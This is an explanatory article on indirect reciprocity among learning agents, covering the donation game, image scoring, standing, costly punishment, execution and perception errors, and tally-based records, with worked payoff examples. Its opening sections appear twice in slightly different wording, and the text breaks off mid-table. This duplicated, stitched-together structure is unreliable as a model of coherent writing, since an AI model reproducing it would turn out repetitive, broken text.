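# Indirect reciprocity and ledgers of past harm among learning agents

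## What is indirect reciprocity, and what does a ledger record?

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation among agents who seldom meet the same partner twice. An agent helps a stranger, others learn of it, and one of them later helps the helper. In direct reciprocity, two agents meet repeatedly and return each other's help or refusals. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) explain that direct reciprocity depends on what an individual remembers about one partner, while indirect reciprocity depends on the collective memory of a group. A ledger is any stored form of that collective memory that agents use in later decisions, such as village gossip, a seller's star rating or a column of numbers in a simulation.

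Biologists and economists developed most of the theory with people and animals in mind. The payoffs work the same way for software agents that deal with many partners, but these agents change their behaviour differently from people and animals.

### The donation game

The standard model is the donation game. Two agents are paired at random, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor may pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. Giving is called cooperation, and withholding is called defection.

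If b = 3 and c = 1, each gift takes one unit from the donor and gives three to the recipient, so a population does better when everyone gives than when everyone refuses. But a donor who will never see the recipient again is one unit better off refusing. Suppose two agents each act once as donor and once as recipient. Each ends up with 2 if both give and 0 if both refuse. If only one refuses, that agent gets 3 and the other loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent gains one unit by refusing whatever the other does, yet both do better if both give.

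Repeated interaction is the familiar way to sustain cooperation. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) compares tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, with constant defection. Tit-for-tat can resist invasion by defectors only if the probability w that the same two agents play another round exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b, which is one third here. In a large crowd, w is close to zero. Indirect reciprocity replaces w with the probability that a partner knows one's record.

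### When helping pays

Nowak's derivation pits two strategies against each other. Defectors never give. Discriminators give unless they know that the partner is a defector, and they know a given partner's reputation with probability q. The payoffs, with numbers for q = 0.5, are these:

| | Partner is a discriminator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator earns | b − c = 2 | −c(1 − q) = −0.5 |
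| Defector earns | b(1 − q) = 1.5 | 0 |

A rare defector among discriminators receives the benefit only from donors who don't know its record, so it earns b(1 − q) on average, where q is the probability that a donor knows a partner's record. Discriminators earn b − c, which is more than the defector earns if q > c/b. In the example, a donor must know the partner's record more than a third of the time. At q = 0.5 the defector earns 1.5 and the discriminators earn 2. At q = 0.2 the defector earns 2.4, so defection spreads.

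In the right-hand column of the table, a lone discriminator among defectors loses half a unit per encounter while the defectors lose nothing, so a population of defectors is also stable at any q below one. To earn more than defectors, discriminators must make up more than half the population when q = 0.5, but only more than an eighth when q = 0.8. So q > c/b is the condition for a ledger to protect cooperation that already exists. Starting cooperation is a separate problem, and a hard one for agents that begin by acting at random.

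The same threshold follows from a single donor's decision. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculated the long-run value of a good reputation. It is exactly one extra benefit b when donors help the good and refuse the bad, and are judged only on their act and the recipient's reputation. A donor who refuses a reputable partner therefore saves c now but loses b later if the later donor knows about the refusal. If the later donor knows with probability q, helping is the better choice when qb > c.

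Nowak presented the result as a necessary condition, and the derivation relies on several simplifying assumptions. It excludes unconditional helpers, who could drift into a population of discriminators and make it easier for defectors to invade. It assumes that agents never make mistakes. It also assumes that discriminators always help other discriminators, including one who has just refused to help a defector. The ledger must therefore distinguish that refusal from a defector's refusal. Image scoring judges an agent by its acts alone, so it treats the two refusals alike. Standing distinguishes them because an agent loses its good reputation only for unjustified defection.

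### What it means to "know" a record

Another difficulty is that q combines two reasons a donor can be ignorant. The recipient's record may be unreadable, or nobody may have been watching when the recipient last acted. Kim and Murase (2025) showed in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* that these have quite different consequences.

Suppose first that records are sometimes unreadable, as in the model in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011). If the benefit of receiving help is b = 3 and the next donor has a one-in-five chance of being able to read the record, a bad record reduces an agent's expected payoff by 0.6. Helping reduces it by 1, so refusing gives the higher payoff, as Nowak's condition implies.

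Now suppose that every record is readable, but observers see only one act in five, and a reputation stays the same until the next observed act. A refusal then leads to a bad reputation only one time in five, but that reputation lasts for an average of five turns as a recipient instead of one, so the agent loses 15 instead of 3. The expected loss is one fifth of 15, or 3, the same as under full observation. Kim and Murase found that this cancellation is general for public reputations, so rarer observation does not change the conditions for stable cooperation.

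That result depends on donors not knowing when they are unobserved. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models donors who do know. Public interactions are always observed, while private ones are observed only with probability q. A "hypocrite" cooperates in public and defects in private. Suppose that 80% of interactions are public and q is 0.1, so that observers see 82% of all acts. A private refusal then gives the donor a bad reputation with probability 0.1, and that reputation lasts about 1.2 turns, because the next public good deed repairs it. The expected loss is about 0.37 units, while refusing saves 1 unit. Cooperating in private would be worthwhile only if b/c were above 8.2. An agent that can detect monitoring therefore faces different incentives from one that can't, even when the overall rate of monitoring is the same.

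### Four choices in a ledger

Whoever builds a ledger must decide what to record, who writes the entries, who can read them, and how an entry expires or is cleared.

Ledger entries can depend on different amounts of context, which Glynatsi and colleagues rank in the field's usual way. A first-order norm uses only the donor's act, a second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's own previous reputation. More context allows finer judgements but requires more information. To decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer needs to know whether the recipient was bad, which depends on how the recipient treated somebody else, and in turn on that person's reputation.

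Most of the theory makes the idealising assumption that the public keeps the ledger and everyone shares one verdict on each agent. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, studied the alternative, in which each observer keeps a separate list and two lists may disagree about the same person. Agents may also influence their own records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), players decide whether to disclose signals about their past actions, and they have an obvious reason to withhold some.

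Records also differ in who can read them and for how long. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) models a one-bit record that only the agent's next partner can see and that has no value afterwards. At the other extreme, anyone can consult a public register for as long as the agent lives.

In the simplest model, each newly observed act overwrites the old verdict, so one good deed restores a good name. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) instead uses a count that never falls. Every agent starts at zero and gains a point for each recorded defection, and two agents cooperate only if both counts are below a threshold K. Noise causes some cooperative acts to be recorded as defections, so K has to allow for these errors. If noise affects one act in fifty, an agent that tries to cooperate fifty times has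 only a 36% chance of still being at zero, so K = 1 would exclude most well-behaved agents. With K = 3, about 92% stay below the threshold. But a higher threshold also lets newcomers defect more times before they lose others' cooperation.

The common forms of ledger fit into this scheme as follows.

| Form | What goes in | Who writes it | Who reads it | How an entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A verdict, good or bad | Observers, by a social norm | Prospective donors | The next observed act overwrites it |
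| Score | Points up for helping, down for refusing | Observers | Prospective donors | Later help offsets earlier refusals |
| Count | One point per recorded defection | Whoever records acts | Both partners at each meeting | It lasts for the agent's lifetime |
| Debt | A harm, with who owes whom | The wronged agent or a shared register | The creditor, and perhaps others | Repayment or a bounded penalty clears it |

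These are typical settings, and a designer can mix them. For example, a label could expire after a month, or a count could be private. A debt differs from the other forms because it names a creditor. The others describe what an agent is like to any observer, but don't specify what would make up for the harm.

### Withholding help and costly punishment

A discriminator does nothing when the recipient has a bad record, so it keeps the payoff c that it would have given up by helping. In costly punishment, the donor gives up α of its own payoff to reduce the recipient's payoff by β. Both are retaliation in the broad sense, but only costly punishment leaves the target worse off than if the two had never met.

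*Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) compares refusing to help players labelled bad with punishing them. It examines all 64 norms that assign the donor a new label based on the donor's act (help, refuse or punish) and the recipient's label. The accuracy of reputations, q, is 1 when labels are always right and 0 when they are random. Refusing to help bad players sustains cooperation when q > c/b, the familiar threshold. Punishing them can sustain it at lower accuracy, because a player labelled bad then loses β to punishment as well as missing out on the benefit b.

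When labels are often wrong, agents punish often, and each punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished. In the paper's example (b = 2, c = 1, α = 1/2, β = 2), refusal gives the population its highest average payoff whenever q is above 1/2. Punishment does best only between 3/7 and 1/2, and below 3/7 the population would be better off if everyone defected. Raising β to 5/2, which strengthens the threat but also makes mistaken punishments more harmful, eliminates even that range.

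Kim and Murase reached a more favorable conclusion about punishment, under different conditions. In their model, donors often cannot read a record but almost never read a wrong one, and the stable cooperative norms prescribe helping anyone whose record is unreadable. Nearly everyone is then in good standing, so the threat of punishment deters defection and agents rarely carry it out. I read the two results as compatible, because punishment does little harm when records are missing but much more when they are false.

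## What is indirect reciprocity, and what does a ledger record?

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation among agents who seldom meet the same partner twice. An agent helps a stranger, others learn of it, and one of them later helps the helper. In direct reciprocity, two agents who keep meeting respond in kind to each other's help or refusal to help. According to Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity relies on what an individual remembers about one partner, while indirect reciprocity relies on the collective memory of a group. A ledger is any stored form of that collective memory that later decisions depend on, such as village gossip, a seller's star rating or a column of numbers in a simulation.

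Biologists and economists developed most of the theory with people and animals in mind. The payoffs work the same way for software agents that deal with many partners, but such agents change their behaviour differently.

### The donation game

The standard model is the donation game. Two agents are paired at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor may give up a payoff c so that the recipient gains a larger payoff b. Donors cooperate by giving and defect by withholding.

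If b = 3 and c = 1, each gift takes one unit from the donor and gives the recipient three. Everyone is therefore better off if all agents give than if all refuse, but a donor who will never see the recipient again is one unit better off refusing. Suppose two agents each act once as donor and once as recipient. Each ends up with 2 if both give and 0 if both refuse. If only one refuses, that agent gets 3 and the other loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each agent gets one unit more by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both give.

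Repeated interaction is a familiar way to sustain cooperation. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) compares constant defection with tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat can resist invasion by defectors only if the probability w that the same two agents play another round exceeds c/b, here one third. In a large population, w is close to zero. Indirect reciprocity replaces w with the probability that a partner knows one's record.

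### When helping pays

Nowak's derivation pits two strategies against each other. Defectors never give. Discriminators give unless they know that the partner is a defector, and they know a given partner's reputation with probability q. The payoffs, with numbers for q = 0.5, are these:

| | Partner is a discriminator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator earns | b − c = 2 | −c(1 − q) = −0.5 |
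| Defector earns | b(1 − q) = 1.5 | 0 |

A rare defector among discriminators collects the benefit only from donors who don't know its record. Discriminators earn more than the defector if b − c > b(1 − q), which rearranges to q > c/b. In the example, a donor must know the partner's record more than a third of the time. The defector earns 1.5 at q = 0.5, less than the discriminators' 2, but at q = 0.2 it earns 2.4 and defection spreads.

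In the right-hand column of the table, a lone discriminator among defectors loses half a unit per encounter while they lose nothing. A population of defectors is therefore stable too, and this holds for any q below one. With q = 0.5, discriminators out-earn defectors only when they make up more than half the population; with q = 0.8, they need to make up just over an eighth. The condition q > c/b therefore concerns whether a ledger can protect cooperation that already exists. Starting cooperation is a separate problem, and it is hard for agents that begin by acting at random.

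The same threshold also follows from a single donor's decision. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) calculated the long-run value of a good reputation in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. It is exactly one extra benefit b when donors help the good and refuse the bad, and are judged only on their act and the recipient's reputation. Refusing a reputable partner therefore saves c now but loses b later if the later donor knows about the refusal. If the later donor knows with probability q, helping is the better choice when qb > c.

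Nowak presented the result as a necessary condition, and its derivation leaves out mistakes and unconditional helpers, who could drift into a population of discriminators and make it vulnerable to defectors. It also assumes that discriminators always help each other, even when one has just refused to help a defector. The ledger must therefore distinguish that refusal from a defector's refusal. Standing does this because an agent loses its good name only for unjustified defection. Image scoring does not, because it judges an agent by its acts alone.

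### What it means to know a record

The parameter q does not distinguish between two reasons a donor may be ignorant. The recipient's record may be unreadable, or nobody may have been watching when the recipient last acted. Kim and Murase (2025) showed in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* that these have quite different consequences.

*Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) models records that are sometimes unreadable. Suppose help adds b = 3 to the recipient's payoff and takes c = 1 from the donor's, and the next donor has a one-in-five chance of being able to read the record. A bad name then lowers a donor's expected payoff by 0.6, which is less than the 1 saved by refusing to help, so refusing gives the higher payoff. The condition q > c/b fails here because q is 1/5 and c/b is 1/3.

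If every record is readable but observers witness only one act in five, and the old reputation persists in between, a refusal earns a bad reputation only one time in five. On average, that reputation then lasts for five turns as a recipient instead of one, and the agent loses 15 instead of 3. The expected loss from a refusal is one fifth of 15, or 3, the same as under full observation. Kim and Murase proved that these two effects cancel in general for public reputations, so rarer observation leaves the conditions for stable cooperation unchanged.

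That result depends on donors not knowing when they are unobserved. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models donors who do know. Public interactions are always observed, and private ones are observed with probability q. A "hypocrite" cooperates in public and defects in private. Suppose that 80% of interactions are public and q is 0.1, so that observers see 82% of all acts. A private refusal then gives the donor a bad reputation with probability 0.1, and the reputation lasts about 1.2 turns, until the donor is next seen cooperating. The expected loss is about 0.37, well below the 1 unit the donor saves by refusing. Donors would gain from cooperating in private only if b/c were above 8.2. An agent's incentives therefore depend on whether it can detect monitoring, even when the overall rate of monitoring is the same.

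### Four choices in a ledger

Anyone who builds a ledger has to decide what it records, who writes the entries, who can read them, and how an entry expires or is cleared.

Glynatsi and colleagues use the field's usual ranking of norms by how much context the entry depends on. Under a first-order norm, it depends only on the donor's act. A second-order norm adds the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm also adds the donor's own previous reputation. More context allows finer judgements but requires more information. To decide whether a refusal was justified, for example, an observer needs to know whether the recipient was bad, which depends on how the recipient treated another agent, whether that agent was bad, and so on.

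Most of the theory assumes that an idealised public writes the ledger, with everyone sharing one verdict on each agent. In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) studied what happens when each observer keeps a separate list and two lists may disagree about the same person. Agents may also influence their own records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), players decide whether to disclose signals about their past actions, and they have an obvious reason to withhold some.

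Records also differ in who can read them and for how long. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) models a one-bit record that only the agent's next partner can see and that has no use afterwards. By contrast, anyone can consult a public register for as long as the agent lives.

The simplest models replace an agent's old verdict each time a new act is observed, so one good deed restores a good name. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) instead uses a count that never falls. Every agent starts at zero and gains a point for each recorded defection, and two agents cooperate only if both counts are below a threshold K. Noise causes some cooperative acts to be recorded as defections, so the choice of K has to allow for these errors. If one cooperative act in fifty is misrecorded, an agent that always tries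 to cooperate has only a 36% chance of still being at zero after fifty acts, so a threshold of one would exclude most well-behaved agents. With K = 3, about 92% would still be below the threshold. But a high threshold also lets newcomers defect for a while without losing cooperation.

The common forms of ledger fit into this scheme as follows.

| Form | What goes in | Who writes it | Who reads it | How an entry ends |
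|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A verdict, good or bad | Observers, by a social norm | Prospective donors | The next observed act overwrites it |
| Score | Points up for helping, down for refusing | Observers | Prospective donors | Later help offsets earlier refusals |
| Count | One point per recorded defection | Whoever records acts | Both partners at each meeting | It lasts for the agent's lifetime |
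| Debt | A harm, with who owes whom | The wronged agent or a shared register | The creditor, and perhaps others | Repayment or a bounded penalty clears it |

These settings are typical, but a designer can mix them. For example, a label could expire after a month, and a count could be private. Only the debt specifies a creditor and a way to make amends.

### Withholding help and costly punishment

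A discriminator responds to a bad record by withholding help, which saves it c. In costly punishment, the donor gives up α of its own payoff to reduce the recipient's by β. Both are retaliation in the broad sense, but only costly punishment leaves the recipient worse off than if the two had never met.

*Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) compares refusing to help bad players with punishing them. It examines all 64 norms that assign the donor a new label based on the donor's act (help, refuse or punish) and the recipient's label. The accuracy of reputations, q, is 1 when labels are always right and 0 when they are random. Refusing to help bad players sustains cooperation when q > c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the recipient. Punishing them can sustain cooperation at lower accuracy,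 because a player labelled bad then loses b + β instead of b, where β is the harm done by punishment.

When labels are often wrong, agents punish often, and each punishment lowers the payoffs of both sides. In the paper's example (b = 2, c = 1, α = 1/2, β = 2), refusal gives the population its highest average payoff whenever q is above 1/2. Punishment does best only when q is between 3/7 and 1/2, and below 3/7 the population would be better off if everyone defected. Raising β to 5/2 eliminates the range where punishment does best, because a harsher penalty strengthens the threat but also increases the loss from each mistake.

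Kim and Murase found a more favorable result for punishment, under different conditions. In their model, donors often cannot read a record but almost never read a wrong one, and the stable cooperative norms prescribe helping anyone whose record is unreadable. Nearly everyone then has a good reputation, so the threat of punishment deters defection and agents rarely carry it out. The two results are compatible because punishment does much more harm when records are wrong than when they are missing.

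### Execution errors and perception errors

A well-meaning agent can get a bad mark through two kinds of error. In an execution error, the donor intends to help but fails, perhaps for lack of resources. In a perception error, the donor helps but the observer sees a refusal. Glynatsi and colleagues also model observers who mistake defection for cooperation, and note that defectors have an incentive to encourage this.

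*Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* combines errors in acting with errors in observing. If intended help fails with probability e₁ and an observer misreads an act with probability e₂, the observer sees cooperation with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂. The last term covers the case in which the help fails but the observer mistakenly sees it succeed. With both rates at 5%, observers record about one in ten intended acts of help as refusals.

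A perception error and an execution error leave the same entry in the ledger, but they need different remedies. A second witness or a better sensor would catch many perception errors. Neither would help with an execution error, because the ledger records the act correctly but misrepresents the intent.

Errors also raise the ratio b/c needed to sustain cooperation. For two much-studied second-order norms, Glynatsi and colleagues found that b/c must exceed 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − e₁)(1 − d)], where d is the chance that a defection is mistaken for cooperation and μ is the chance that the verdict is reversed. This threshold is about 1.54 when all three error rates are 10% and 3.56 when they are 25%, so at the higher rate the example game, whose ratio is 3, no longer supports these norms.

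### Learning by reward

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and reward. At each step, it takes an action in some situation and receives a number, the reward. A simple version estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another. After each action, it moves that action's estimate slightly towards the result, which includes the immediate reward and the estimated value of the new situation.

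In the donation game, helping brings an immediate reward of −1, and the return comes later, from another agent, through the ledger. The incentive to help therefore depends on the value of the new situation. Glynatsi and colleagues note that, in their analysis, the value of a good reputation is the difference between two quantities that correspond to state values in reinforcement learning. Learners usually discount later rewards, so the length of the delay matters. Suppose that q = 0.5, so that a refusal reduces later reward by 1.5 on average, and that the learner discounts by 10% a step. If the loss arrives one step later, it counts as 1.35, which is more than the 1 lost by helping, so helping is better. If it arrives ten steps later, it counts as 0.52, so refusing is better, even though the ledger and the partners are the same.

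Agents in the evolutionary models do not learn in this way. They usually play with fixed strategies over a short time scale and switch strategies according to payoffs over a long one, as *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* describes. Ohtsuki and colleagues (2015) assume that selection is much slower than the updating of reputations, so reputations settle before strategies change. The norm is usually fixed too. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* explains that standard models impose one norm on everyone from outside and let agents choose among only four rules: help everyone, help no one, help the good, or help the bad. Theorists then check whether a population is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare deviant would earn less than the rest.

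None of these simplifications holds for a reinforcement learner. It changes its behaviour while the ledger is still filling up, and its partners are changing too. At the start, when nobody yet acts on labels, a good label brings no benefit and helping only lowers an agent's reward. A stability result therefore identifies behaviour that learners might keep once they reach it, but does not show whether they would reach it. Language-model agents differ again because the text in their context or inherited instructions can change their behaviour without changing the underlying network.

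### Sequential social dilemmas

In the donation game, an agent defects with a single move. In a sequential social dilemma, a simulated world that unfolds over many steps, cooperation and defection are long courses of action. One example is an orchard where apples regrow quickly if several remain on the tree, but not at all once it is bare. At each step an agent can walk, pick an apple, or fire a beam that removes another agent for a while. Restraint over hundreds of steps is cooperation and stripping the trees is defection, but no single step can be classified as either, so someone must decide which stretches of behaviour to record in the ledger. Firing the beam is even harder to classify, because an agent may use it to stop a neighbour from stripping a tree or to remove a restrained neighbour and have the tree to itself.

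## Why is counting past defections not enough?

A ledger that counts only what each agent has done is easy to keep, because observers don't need to know anything about the recipient. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, showed that such a ledger can sustain cooperation in a simulation. Within five years, other theorists argued that self-interested agents would not use the ledger as the simulation requires.

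### Image scoring

Every player in the model has a public image score that starts at zero, rises by one each time the player helps as a donor, and falls by one each time the player refuses. A strategy is a whole number k, and a player helps if the recipient's score is at least k. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. Scores range from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helps everybody and a player with k = 6 helps nobody.

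Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with b = 1 and c = 0.1, starting from a random mix of strategies. In each generation they drew 125 random pairs of donor and recipient, so a player had 2.5 interactions on average and almost no chance of meeting the same partner again. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited the strategy but not the score. After 150 generations almost everyone had k = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps a newcomer, and by generation 166 every other strategy had died out.

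Cooperation was less secure once one offspring in a thousand took up a random new strategy. Players who help everybody slowly spread through populations of discriminators. Nothing selects against these unconditional helpers while everyone is cooperating, because discriminators are helping everyone too. Once unconditional helpers are common, defectors can exploit them. Discriminators eventually displace the defectors, and the cycle starts again. In runs without unconditional helpers, cooperation lasted much longer.

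In a simplified version of the model, a player's score depends only on their last act. Defectors win if the share of discriminators falls below c(2 − w)/(bwq), where w is now the probability that the generation continues for another round and q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. With b = 3, c = 1, full knowledge and ten rounds on average, discriminators must make up at least 41% of the population to prevent this.

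Cooperation was also less common when only some players saw each act. Nowak and Sigmund ran the simulation with about ten observers per interaction and the same number of interactions per player in every group. Over many generations, strategies with k ≤ 0 had an average share of 90% in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

### The price of refusing a defector

The same paper acknowledges that a discriminator who refuses to help a low scorer lowers its own score. In *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) argued analytically that it would not be in an individual's interest to use image scoring, even though the strategy had won in simulations of small, isolated groups.

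In the example game (b = 3, c = 1), suppose a player's score is their last act, everyone else is a discriminator, and donors always know the recipient's score. A donor now meets a known defector.

| Donor's choice | Payoff now | Payoff when next a recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the defector | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The donor earns two more units by helping. The payoffs would be the same if the recipient had always helped others, because the score depends only on the donor's act. A self-interested donor in this population should therefore help everyone, including defectors.

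Discriminating is still not a donor's best strategy when knowledge is less complete. Helping any recipient benefits the donor only when q is above c/b, which is one third here, so a donor does best by helping everyone when q is above that level and no one when q is below it. Only when q is exactly one third does a donor do equally well by discriminating. So when q is above c/b, a population of discriminators is protected from defectors, but each discriminator would do better by helping everyone.

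A running total gives players slightly more room to refuse others than a last-act score does. In a population where everyone plays k = 0, a player with a score of +3 can refuse three defectors and still receive help. But the same player could refuse three reliable helpers just as safely, so this extra room gives no reason to refuse defectors in particular.

Nowak and Sigmund also tried strategies that take the donor's own score into account. Some players helped if the recipient's score was high enough or their own was low. Others helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was below a ceiling, on the view that a player with a high score gains little by raising it further. Between 55% and 80% of interactions were cooperative, depending on the rule and on how much players knew. When donors looked only at their own score, fewer than 0.1% were. A self-interested donor would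 look only at its own score, so cooperation in these simulations depends on donors also considering the recipient's score, which they have no selfish reason to do.

### How errors spread

If nobody makes a mistake, discriminators who all start with good scores never meet anyone they should refuse, so they are never harmed by refusing. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, added errors to the analysis and concluded that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity when errors occur.

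Errors alone can make cooperation collapse in a population with no defectors. Suppose every player is a discriminator, acts once per round as a donor, and has a score that reflects its last act. Suppose also that 5% of attempts to help fail. After one round, 5% of players have a bad score. In the next round, the donors who meet them refuse to help, as their strategy requires, and get bad scores themselves, while 5% of the remaining attempts fail. Each round therefore multiplies the share of good scores by 0.95. Fewer than half the players have a good score after 14 rounds, and about a tenth do after 45.

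Unconditional helpers avoid most of this. Suppose past errors have left one recipient in ten with a bad score, and ignore new errors, which hurt both kinds of player equally. A discriminator helps nine partners in ten, so it has a good score nine times in ten and earns 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.8 per round. An unconditional helper among discriminators earns 2. Unconditional helpers therefore have an advantage here, whereas in the error-free model they could spread only by chance.

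They keep that advantage until discriminators fall to a third of the population. A bad score then lowers its owner's payoff by one third of 3, or 1, the same amount the owner gains by refusing to help. A defector never helps anyone but still receives help from two thirds of donors, so it earns 2, the same as everyone else. If the share of discriminators falls any lower, defectors earn the most.

Panchanathan and Boyd found that standing, a rule that excuses agents for refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation, keeps cooperation stable even when errors occur.

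### Games in which a tally is enough

The case against counting rests on the donation game, where an agent gives up the same payoff by helping whatever the partner is like. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) studied other prisoner's dilemmas, in which both agents move at once. Each agent again carries a tally of recorded defections that never falls. Under the paper's GrimK strategy, two agents cooperate only if both tallies are below a threshold K. Defecting against an agent whose tally has reached K still adds a point to the defector's own tally, so this ledger does not excuse justified refusals either.

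Clark and colleagues set the payoff from mutual cooperation at 1 and from mutual defection at 0. An agent that defects against a cooperator gains an extra g, and an agent that cooperates with a defector loses l. When agents live long and noise is rare, GrimK can sustain cooperation if

g < l/(1 + l),

and cannot if g is greater than l/(1 + l).

In words, the temptation to cheat a cooperative partner (g) must be considerably smaller than the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects (l). This is because a recorded defection brings the same future loss whoever the partner was. That loss must be greater than g, or the agent would cheat partners with good records, and less than l, or the agent would cooperate with partners who have bad records to protect its own record. Both can hold only if g is less than l. Economists call this condition strategic complementarity, and Clark and colleagues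 give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is always risky but much less so when others join in.

In the donation game, g and l both equal c/(b − c), which is one half in the example. A future loss cannot be both larger and smaller than one half, so this is the same objection as the one to image scoring, in different notation.

The full condition is stricter than g < l because agents with different tallies have different amounts to lose. An agent with a clean record can defect several more times before reaching the threshold K, and Clark and colleagues prove that it will resist cheating only if the share of agents below K exceeds g. An agent one point short of K would lose all future cooperation if it defected again. If cooperators are too common, this agent has so much to lose that it would rather cooperate with an excluded partner, and take the loss, than risk reaching K. With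 long lives and little noise, this caps the share of agents below K at l/(1 + l). Since the share must also exceed g, the full condition is g < l/(1 + l).

| Game | g | l | l/(1 + l) | Largest share below the threshold, with long lives and little noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 3 and c = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
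| Weak complementarity | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Strong complementarity | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 71% |

In the top two games, no strategy that relies only on each agent's own past acts gives agents a strict incentive to cooperate. In the third game, strategies other than GrimK might sustain some cooperation. Even in the fourth game, two agents cooperate only if both are below the threshold, which happens in about half of all meetings.

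The share of agents who stay below the threshold depends heavily on K. Clark and colleagues traced how tallies change when agents live for five rounds on average and noise affects 2% of cooperative acts. With K = 1, the share settles at about 25%, because a single error excludes an agent and everyone who then meets that agent also gets a mark. With K = 2, it settles at almost 99% if everyone starts with a clean record, but at only about 65% if everyone starts excluded. These figures assume that all agents follow the strategy, and whether they would want to depends on the payoffs. Constant defection is also still an equilibrium.

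A ledger that records what both partners did can distinguish a defection against a cooperator from a defection against a defector. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that such records can sustain any action that leaves agents strictly better off than the worst the others could impose on them. Records of an agent's own acts alone sustain fewer actions.

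### How people judge a refusal

Theory favours ledgers that take account of why an agent refused to help, but people may not keep such ledgers. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an early experiment with eight groups of ten Swiss students, who could pay 2 francs to give another player 4. In seven of the groups, the players who received money had higher image scores on average than those who didn't. That result fits image scoring and standing equally well, since both norms predict that helpful people will get help.

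Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, designed an experiment to distinguish image scoring from standing. Each of their 23 groups had seven players, who played for 16 rounds, and one player in each group had secret instructions to refuse every request. Under either norm, the others should stop giving to this player. Under image scoring, donors who refused this player should then receive less help themselves, but under standing they should not be penalized, because their refusals were justified. Donors in all the groups could see how a recipient had acted, and in 12 groups they could also see the record of whoever the recipient had dealt with.

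Players penalised donors who had refused the uncooperative player almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The donors also made up for these refusals by being more generous to everyone else, which would have been pointless if they had expected others to excuse them. They evidently thought that refusing hurt their reputation and that giving to others could repair it, much as a running score allows.

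The additional information made no obvious difference. Milinski suggests this is because all the players had already watched every interaction, so the result is weak evidence of what people do when they can't otherwise get the information. He gives a practical reason for their preference. An observer may have to trace a chain of earlier refusals to decide whether a refusal was justified, and can't decide if one of them is missing. A score of +15, however, stays positive even if the observer missed a few acts. Because numerical scores tolerate such gaps, theorists have become interested in them again, including the graded scores in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*.

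Asking people for their opinion gives a less clear-cut answer than watching them play. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* reports scenario experiments in Japan. In the first, 200 participants rated donors who helped or refused recipients of good or bad reputation. The experiments found that people see refusing a bad recipient as neither justified nor unjustified. This falls between the two norms, since image scoring would lower the donor's reputation for refusing and standing would not.

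## When does a ledger treat retaliation as justified?

Under image scoring, a donor loses its good reputation by refusing to help anyone, including a defector. Second-order norms can remove that penalty because they judge the donor by the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action. An observer then has four cases to judge, since the donor can help or refuse a recipient who is either good or bad. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (2024) describes the four norms that theorists study most often. These norms give the same judgments whenever the recipient is good.

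| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
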